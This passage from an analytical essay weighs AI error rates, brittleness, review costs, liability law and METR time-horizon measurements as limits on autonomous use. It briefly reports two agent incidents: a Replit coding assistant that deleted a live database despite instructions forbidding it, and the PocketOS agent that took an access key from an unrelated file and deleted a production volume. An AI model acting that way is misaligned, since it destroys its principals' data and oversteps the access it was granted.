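# Brittleness and error rates as limits on the autonomous economic use of machine learning, and the evidence that would show them being overcome

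## What is the argument that errors hold back autonomous AI?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Programs of this kind read X-rays, steer cars, answer customers and write software, and many do it well most of the time. According to an argument that goes back at least to the first self-driving cars, businesses still need people involved because the remaining mistakes are too frequent, too unpredictable or too serious, and because finding them takes much of the time that the machine was meant to save.

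One can accept this argument and still recognize how capable AI is. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. People disagree about how far this success extends to work that no one checks.

### The basic terms

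An *error rate* is the share of attempts at a task that end in a wrong or unacceptable result. A sorting machine that sends 2 parcels in every 100 to the wrong town has an error rate of 2%. Engineers often measure reliability in *nines*. A 99% success rate is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine cuts the error rate tenfold. A machine that sorts 10,000 parcels a day would send 100 to the wrong town at two nines and ten at three nines.

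A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a single number, the average share of tasks done correctly. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a database. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, rather than only suggest a flight as a chatbot would.

In *assisted use*, a person reviews or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect, while in *autonomous use* the output takes effect without that check. For example, an email program is assisting when it drafts replies for its owner to read and send, and working autonomously when it sends replies overnight without review. Economists make a similar distinction. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a firm that chooses between manual labour, labour with help from AI,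 and automation for each step of a job.

*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance when inputs or conditions differ slightly from those in a system's training or testing. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of speech software that understands a caller from New York City but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. Similarly, an AI agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan", an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A common cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it meets in use, as when a car that learned to follow painted lines on dry roads first drives in snow.

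### Why a good average can hide a bad worst case

Suppose two bookkeeping agents each process 1,000 invoices and get ten wrong. One misspells ten suppliers' names, and each misspelling costs $5 to fix. The other misspells nine names and pays a $500,000 invoice twice. Both agents are 99% accurate, but the first agent's errors cost its owner $50, while the second's cost $500,045 if nobody recovers the duplicate payment.

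Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a task ends in error of type *i*, and *c*ᵢ the cost of that error. Average accuracy is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ, and the expected loss per task is Σ*p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. The costs appear only in the second expression, so measuring accuracy more precisely will not reveal them. Because the expected loss is still an average, a firm that would be bankrupted by one double payment also has to know how large the largest *c*ᵢ is and how rarely that error occurs. Engineers call this worst-case performance.

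A mean success rate also cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random, which is one of Rabanser and colleagues' main complaints about benchmarks. If an agent gets 90% of invoices right and always fails on the handwritten ones, its owner can send those to a clerk and let the others through. If it instead fails on a random tenth, someone has to look at every invoice, even though the accuracy is the same.

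Some test sets are also too small to measure very high reliability. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, alyssavance (2022) observed that top models get about 99.9% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The test set holds 10,000 images, so that score amounts to about ten mistakes, and a handful of the images are ambiguous. The test therefore can't distinguish a system that is right 99.99% of the time from one that is right 99.9999% of the time. That hardly matters for reading digits, but it matters a good deal for driving, where, on alyssavance's rough estimates, people make fatal errors at a rate many orders of magnitude lower than the models' error rate on MNIST.

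Reliability engineers therefore ask for more than a benchmark score. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) accept a claim of reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence for those exact conditions. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability rather than reliability, and that changing the model, prompt or tool can invalidate earlier evidence.

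### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In much valuable work, errors are very expensive.
2. Learning systems err more often, or less predictably, than such work can tolerate.
3. Checking their output uses up the saving.
4. Removing the remaining errors is slow and costly.
5. Autonomous use therefore lags behind what benchmark scores suggest.

Errors can be expensive for firms that use AI. Pan and colleagues describe a Deloitte Australia report for the government that cited works that do not exist and included an invented court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Some firms have avoided such risks by giving the model almost nothing to do. When alyssavance worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, the language model could not generate any text, and staff had to approve every spoken line in advance.

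This premise would be false if most valuable work were forgiving of mistakes, as brainstorming and first drafts are. It would also be weaker if firms could redesign strict jobs to be more forgiving. Alyssavance's readers made a good objection on this point, which is that today's jobs were built around the mistakes people make. Road and vehicle designers spent a century making drivers' mistakes survivable, and their work accounts for some of drivers' reliability. Similar effort might make jobs tolerate the different mistakes that machines make.

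The claim that learning systems err too often for the work is a statistical claim about machine learning, because it compares a measured error rate with a required one. In *New Paper*, a post announcing their study of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that autonomous operation in high-stakes settings requires three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They give that range as their view, without deriving it, and a less dangerous job would need fewer nines. The claim would be refuted for a particular job if measured error rates were low enough to meet the requirement, or if a system erred fairly often but stopped to ask when it was likely to be wrong. One of alyssavance's readers guessed that a digit reader could reach six or seven nines if it answered "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%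 of images. Another replied that more complicated tasks would each take a lot of engineering.

The effort of checking is also an economic matter, and it varies enormously from task to task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a simple model of it. Let *E* be the size of a job and *H* the human effort it requires. For routine work that software can check, such as a small bug fix with a good set of tests, *H* stays roughly constant however large the job grows. For routine work that only a person can judge, such as a standard report, *H* is proportional to *c*ᵥ*E*, where *c*ᵥ is the effort of reviewing one unit of output. If reviewing a page takes nearly as long as writing it, automation saves almost no time.

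So the premise already fails wherever work can easily be tested automatically, and it would fail much more widely if AI could do the reviewing. A reader of *AI's Reliability Gap*, a June 2026 essay, proposed this. Software companies manage unreliable programmers by having other people test and review their code, and the reader suggested that different models could play each of those roles. But the reviewers may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates would understate the chance that they all fail.

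The claim that the last errors are slow and expensive to remove is mainly about machine learning, though it has financial consequences. In alyssavance's experience, each additional nine of reliability typically takes another unit of engineering effort. Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Cummings describes this effort in driverless cars. When the software misreads a road sign because a branch hides it, engineers collect more pictures of signs behind branches, and they may have to do so again for every new sensor or set of conditions.

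A general method that cut all kinds of error at once would make this premise false. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether more computing per answer or more reinforcement learning (training by reward) might do this. They note that a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, although they do not think a straight line is the right model.

The conclusion is an empirical claim about what businesses do, and it could be false even if errors are frequent and expensive, because firms may automate anyway. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that they will. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result, and competition pushes firms to skip verification and let hidden risks build up. On that view, errors make autonomous use much more dangerous without delaying it much. Demirer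 and colleagues give another reason firms may automate despite errors. When AI already handles the steps before and after a given step in a job, a firm may do best to automate that step too, even if people have the advantage at it, to keep the chain of automated steps unbroken.

### From aircraft to AI agents

Engineers in dangerous industries distinguished reliability from average performance long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Aviation works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor can fail. In the 1970s NASA introduced "technology readiness levels", a scale from early research to proven operation, so that its programmes could judge how mature a new technology was.

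Self-driving cars brought this tradition into contact with machine learning. Companies gave impressive demonstrations, mostly in sunshine and on well-marked roads, and then retreated from their promises of full autonomy. Cummings argued in 2021 that the industry had mistaken demonstrations for readiness. A year later alyssavance noted that Google's project was thirteen years old and still not in large-scale use, while image and language models had improved quickly. The proposed explanation was that benchmarks measure average performance, while driving requires good performance even in the worst case.

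*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than humans and cites public resistance to them as an obstacle to progress. The error argument can therefore explain at most a long delay in self-driving cars, not a permanent barrier to them.

By then the argument had shifted to agents. Rabanser and colleagues list some of the incidents that prompted the shift, including one in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In their own tests, reliability improved far less than accuracy. *AI's Reliability Gap* used findings like these to forecast that AI is unlikely to displace most white-collar workers in the foreseeable future, though it acknowledges how little anyone knows about how reliability grows as models improve.

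Other researchers give errors a smaller role. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with experts about what stands between current models and the automation of most mental work. It lists reliability as one obstacle, along with weak performance on tasks that are hard to verify, trouble learning on the job and a shortage of original ideas. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that new methods, products built on them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. If they are right, there would be a gap between benchmark scores and workplace use even if models made no mistakes, so the gap alone is poor evidence that errors cause it.

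A trade that has already reorganised around AI offers better evidence. *AI's Reliability Gap* uses software as its example, citing a study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Coding agents raised the developers' activity by 180% but their product releases by only 30%. Time spent checking and repairing code could account for the difference, but so could extra code that nobody needed to release.

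## At what error rate does unsupervised work pay?

A firm can estimate the few quantities that determine whether checking an AI system's output uses up the gain from automation. For example, a retailer can have a clerk decide each refund request, have an AI system decide it and a clerk review the decision, or let the AI system pay out on its own.

### The break-even conditions

Let *s* be what the retailer saves on each task by using the machine instead of the clerk, before counting any errors. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *h* the clerk's, and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. Replacing the clerk with the unsupervised machine saves *s* and adds (*p* − *h*)*L* in expected losses, so it pays when

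*s* > (*p* − *h*)*L*.

Review costs *r* per task and catches a share *d* of the errors. If a caught error costs nothing to put right, the reviewed machine costs *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* per task in checking and missed errors. The unsupervised machine costs *pL* in errors and nothing in checking. It is the cheaper of the two when *pL* < *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, which simplifies to

*p* < *r*/(*dL*).

Suppose the machine saves $5 a task, an uncaught error costs $200, review costs $1.50, and reviewers catch 90% of errors. By the first condition, the machine's error rate can exceed the clerk's by up to 2.5 percentage points (5/200). By the second, it has to be below about 0.83% (1.50/180) before the retailer should do without a reviewer. If clerks get 1% of refunds wrong, the net saving per task compared with a clerk is:

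| Machine's error rate | Unsupervised machine | Reviewed machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $6.00 | $5.40 |
| 2% | $3.00 | $5.10 |
| 5% | −$3.00 | $4.50 |

At a 2% error rate, the machine makes twice as many mistakes as the clerk. Running it unsupervised still saves the retailer money, but keeping a reviewer would save more.

The second condition does not include the saving *s*, so cheaper AI gives firms more reason to use it but doesn't affect whether they should check its work. Cheaper checking makes unsupervised use harder to justify. A tool that halved the reviewer's time would also halve the error rate at which the reviewer becomes unnecessary, to about 0.42%.

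Correcting a caught error usually costs something. If it costs *f*, the second condition becomes *p* < *r*/(*d*(*L* − *f*)), and with *f* = $20 the threshold rises only slightly, to 0.93%. With the same correction cost, the reviewed machine beats the clerk at any error rate up to about 14%. So in this example a firm could profitably adopt AI with review when the machine fails one time in seven, but errors would have to fall roughly fifteenfold before it paid to remove the reviewer.

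### When one failure outweighs the rest

A rare but expensive failure can wipe out the savings from unsupervised work. If the machine, once in 10,000 tasks, refunds a long list of customers who never asked, at a cost of $100,000, the expected loss on every task rises by $10. A machine with an ordinary error rate of 0.5% then goes from saving $6 a task to losing $4, assuming that clerks never make this mistake. If reviewers catch it nine times in ten, the reviewed machine still saves $4.40 a task.

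The machine's overall error rate has risen only from 0.50% to 0.51%, but it would now lose $3 a task even if it made no ordinary errors, so the severity of errors can matter more than their frequency. Halving the ordinary errors would save 50 cents a task, while halving the frequency of the large failure would save $5. For the unsupervised machine to beat the clerk again, the large failure would have to occur less than about once in 17,000 tasks, and to beat the reviewed machine, less than once in 150,000.

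*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The loss was so large only because the key allowed the deletion.

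An agent that controls little of value can fail often without doing much damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000. The paper calls the financial losses trivial. They could hardly have been large, since the agent controlled little beyond a small shop's stock and prices.

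Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately. They record how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and weight each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. They sensibly leave the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in would hide rare catastrophes. Their scale cannot replace an estimate in money, because its worst violation counts four times as much as its mildest, while the retailer's large failure costs 500 times as much as an ordinary one.

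### Why some work tolerates frequent errors

A high error rate is tolerable if mistakes do little harm or if checking is quick and thorough. A writer who asks for ten headlines and dislikes nine has lost a few seconds. Someone searching for a document can tell at a glance that a result is wrong. A test suite can do much of the checking of code with almost no human time, and it catches whatever errors the tests cover. *L* is small in the first two cases, and *r* is small in all three. A tax return has neither advantage, because a reviewer may have to redo much of the work to find a mistake, and a missed one may lead to a penalty years later.

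Early adoption fits this account. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that these spread first because people can verify such output in seconds. It predicts that verification will become the scarce resource as agents take on longer tasks.

In a model by Demirer and colleagues, a worker prompts the AI and checks its output, which takes time *t*ᴬ, and repeats this until the output is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *t*ᴬ/*q*. Using AI on a single step saves time when *t*ᴬ/*q* is less than *t*ᴹ, the time the worker would need to do the step by hand. For example, if an attempt takes a quarter of the manual time, using AI saves time as long as more than a quarter of attempts succeed.

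One check can also cover several steps. In one of their numerical examples, a job has three steps, which AI completes with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. Choosing the method that takes less worker time for each step separately means doing the first two by hand and giving the third to AI, which takes 35.4 units of worker time in total. Giving all three to AI and checking only the final result takes 15.6 units, even though about three attempts in four fail.

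The result depends on a perfect check. The model has no counterpart to *L*, because the worker catches every failure and a failure leads only to another attempt. If the worker accepted one bad result in ten, more than a fifth of the finished work in this example would be wrong. Some agents also cause harm before there is a result to check. The PocketOS agent deleted the database partway through its task, so a review of its finished code would have come too late.

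### Steps that depend on one another

The break-even conditions treat each task separately, but in many businesses one bad step spoils the others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled this kind of production and named the model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each of *n* tasks has a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that is expected to survive the way a worker performs that task. A *q* of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one product in 20, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

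E(*y*) = *k*ᵅ(∏*q*ᵢ)*nB*,

where *k* is capital, α governs how much capital adds, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, a restaurant cannot make up for one mediocre chef by hiring a second.

Suppose a product worth $1,000 goes through five steps, and the firm replaces a person of quality 0.99 at one step with a machine of quality 0.90. If the other four steps have a quality of 0.99, the change costs the firm $86 a product. If they have a quality of 0.90, it costs only $59. On this logic, careful producers have more to lose than sloppy ones from an unreliable machine, and should adopt it later. Kremer similarly concluded that firms with skilled workers will pay the most for another skilled worker.

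The order of the steps matters too, since a late mistake destroys more finished work than an early one. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if their work was acceptable. As long as machines are less reliable than people, the same reasoning favours giving machines the early steps and having a person do the last one.

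*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applied the model to AI and added a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can spend more care on strategy.

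This can make automation faster than the break-even conditions suggest. If a worker divides an eight-hour day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each is the fraction of the day spent on it, a product worth $1,000 at full quality is worth 0.5 × 0.5 of that, or $250. A machine that does the first task at a quality of only 0.4 is worse than the worker was, but it lets the worker spend all day on the second task, which raises the product's value to $400. So O-ring production penalises unreliable machines but does not by itself imply slow automation, because a firm also gains when its workers can give more attention to the remaining tasks.

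Adoption tends to be uneven because tasks depend on each other. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if the technology improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues find a similar effect when one check can cover several adjacent steps, which favours giving those steps to AI together. They also found some evidence that firms behave this way. Among workflows with the same share of steps that AI could help with, firms used AI for fewer of those steps when they were scattered.

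Whether the remaining human work gains value depends on whether the machine can also do it. In the two-task example, if only the worker can do the second task, the worker's contribution rises from $400 to $900 as the machine's quality on the first improves from 0.4 to 0.9. If the machine can do both tasks equally well, the firm's alternative to the worker improves too. At a quality of 0.4, the machine alone makes a product worth $160, so the worker adds $240. At 0.9, it makes one worth $810, so the worker adds only $90. Gans likewise warns that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible.

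In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, as pushandutt describes them in *How to AI?*, AI makes most tasks extremely productive, but the shrinking set of tasks that still need people holds back total output. Average income in the simulations therefore grows only modestly faster than its trend for quite a while, even though automation advances quickly.

### Who bears the loss

In the calculations so far, the firm that uses the machine bears the whole loss from an error. If it pays only a share λ, then λ*L* replaces *L* in both conditions. For a retailer that pays a fifth of the cost of its errors, unsupervised refunds are cheaper than the clerk until the machine's error rate is 12.5 percentage points above the clerk's, and cheaper than reviewed refunds until the machine's error rate reaches about 4.2%. At an error rate of 3%, the retailer would dismiss the reviewer, although the retailer and its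 customers together would be better off if the reviewer stayed. This is one way that skipping verification can be what *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls "privately rational".

Liability law helps set λ. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating that policy.

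Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

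The ruling left companies some protection. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms would have shifted the loss to the customer. Few misled customers would pursue a refund this far. If one in ten did, each misled customer would cost the airline an average of about C$81 in awards.

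Other courts and legislators have refused to let companies blame the machine or the user. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Google therefore could not leave the cost of verification to its readers. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

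Under these rules, victims bear the loss from errors that happen despite reasonable care. Every learning system has some error rate, and a firm that tested its agent thoroughly might not be negligent when the agent fails. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under strict liability, where the injured party does not have to prove carelessness, λ would be much closer to 1.

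In October 2026, American law had not settled whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay for harm caused by an agent. The Trump administration preferred lawsuits under existing law to new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is enough. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by agents and, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), applies to both developers and operators.

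The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its member states must write a new product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will then be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and lawmakers are split over bringing it back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Legislators have also postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

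Most office work that firms might hand to agents puts money at risk rather than people's safety. For financial losses, the contract may matter more than the new directive. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any losses from its AI agent.

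## How do small errors add up over a long task?

The break-even conditions use the error rate for a whole task, which for an agent depends on how many steps the task takes. The retailer could do without a reviewer once fewer than 0.83% of refunds went wrong. If a refund takes 20 steps and any wrong step spoils it, each step can go wrong only about once in 2,400 attempts to stay below that rate.

### The arithmetic of independent steps

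If each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, an agent completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *q*ⁿ. This is the same multiplication as Kremer's, with one agent doing every step instead of a line of workers. At 99% per step, the agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it needs 99.99% per step, which means cutting its error rate per step from 1% to 0.01%.

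The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *q*.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that compounding magnifies small improvements as well as small errors. An agent whose per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% gains half a percentage point on a single-step test, but the length of task it can complete half the time doubles, from 69 steps to 138. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while agents take on longer and longer tasks.

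Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used the same arithmetic against language models in general, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" from a debate at New York University in March 2023. These models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He argued that if each token has a chance *e* of making a correct answer impossible, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. Models now write working programs and correct proofs longer than that, so either *e* is tiny or the formula leaves something out.

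Raising the accuracy per step to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing a task only if every step carries the same, independent risk of error. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten and errs at 10% of the steps in the remaining task. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, for which the formula predicts that it will complete 37% of 100-step tasks, but it completes 90% of them.

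The formula also treats every mistake as final. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it too completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Coding agents can often do this, because a failed test reveals the mistake and they can rewrite the code. Other mistakes cannot be repaired, as when the PocketOS agent deleted the live database.

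### Measuring tasks in human time

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers need another measure of length. The research organisation METR introduced one, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a stated chance of success, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

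METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses a version of the test with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It uses estimated times for the rest. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

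To turn these results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale. In the form that METR (2026) gives, an agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is equivalent to

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The horizon at any other success rate *s* is then *h*(1/*s* − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β) and the 99% horizon is *h* × (1/99)^(1/β).

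### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one number to estimate. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, the hazard being the chance of failing in the next moment after succeeding so far. The agent's success rate then halves with every additional 50% horizon (*T*₅₀), much as a radioactive sample decays:

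*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord thought the model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

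If the hazard is constant, the horizon at success rate *s* is *T*₅₀ × ln *s* / ln 0.5, where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. The numbers 69 and 693 also appear in the earlier table, which uses the same arithmetic with steps instead of minutes.

The model also implies a delay between an agent's first successes at a given task length and reliable performance. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that at that pace, agents would reach 99% success at any given length about four years after they reached 50%, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another two years. METR later estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the delay would be a little over two years, plus 14 months for each further nine.

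If the hazard is constant, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons were generally between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

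Later models departed further from the prediction. tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. The table compares them with the figures METR first published for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured by March 2026.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's estimate | 2 h 17 min | 14 h 30 min |
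| 80% horizon, constant hazard | 44 min | 4 h 40 min |
| 80% horizon, METR's estimate | 25 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 99% horizon, constant hazard | 2 min | 13 min |
| 99% horizon, logistic curve through METR's two estimates | 29 s | 9 s |

The constant-hazard prediction for the 80% horizon was nearly twice METR's estimate for GPT-5 and more than four times its estimate for Opus 4.6. The gap is even wider at 99% reliability. At that level, a firm could trust Opus 4.6 with tasks that take a human 13 minutes under a constant hazard, but only nine seconds under the logistic curve.

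### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The last row of the table also implies that Opus 4.6 is less reliable than GPT-5 on very short tasks, although its 50% horizon is six times as long. This is probably due largely to the shape of the logistic curve, on which the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get very short. Real models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and METR explains that these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

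By the time of that explanation, METR had corrected a separate mistake in its fitting, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had fallen to just under 12 hours. METR then refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A logistic curve with a 50% horizon of nine hours and an 80% horizon of two hours has a 99% horizon of almost four minutes, about 25 times the figure in the table.

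METR also tried a curve that levels off at 99.5% success however short the task, a ceiling loosely based on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. An agent that followed this curve would have no 99.9% horizon, because it would fail even the shortest tasks once in 200 attempts. Dividing work into smaller pieces would not raise its success rate to 99.9%.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post, he credits Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has a second number, *k*, that lets the hazard rise (*k* above 1) or fall (*k* below 1) as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. Agents would then succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less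 often on shorter ones, which are the tasks a firm would want to leave unsupervised.

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain" and that much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

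Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. After METR revised its tasks and testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimates are imprecise partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate at which horizons are growing is much more certain than how long they are.

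The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty grows with human time. They found it nearly constant between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range a shorter task would barely improve an agent's chances. The link between human time and difficulty may be even weaker outside METR's tests, since success in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, has little to do with a project's length.

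METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

### Some tasks always fail

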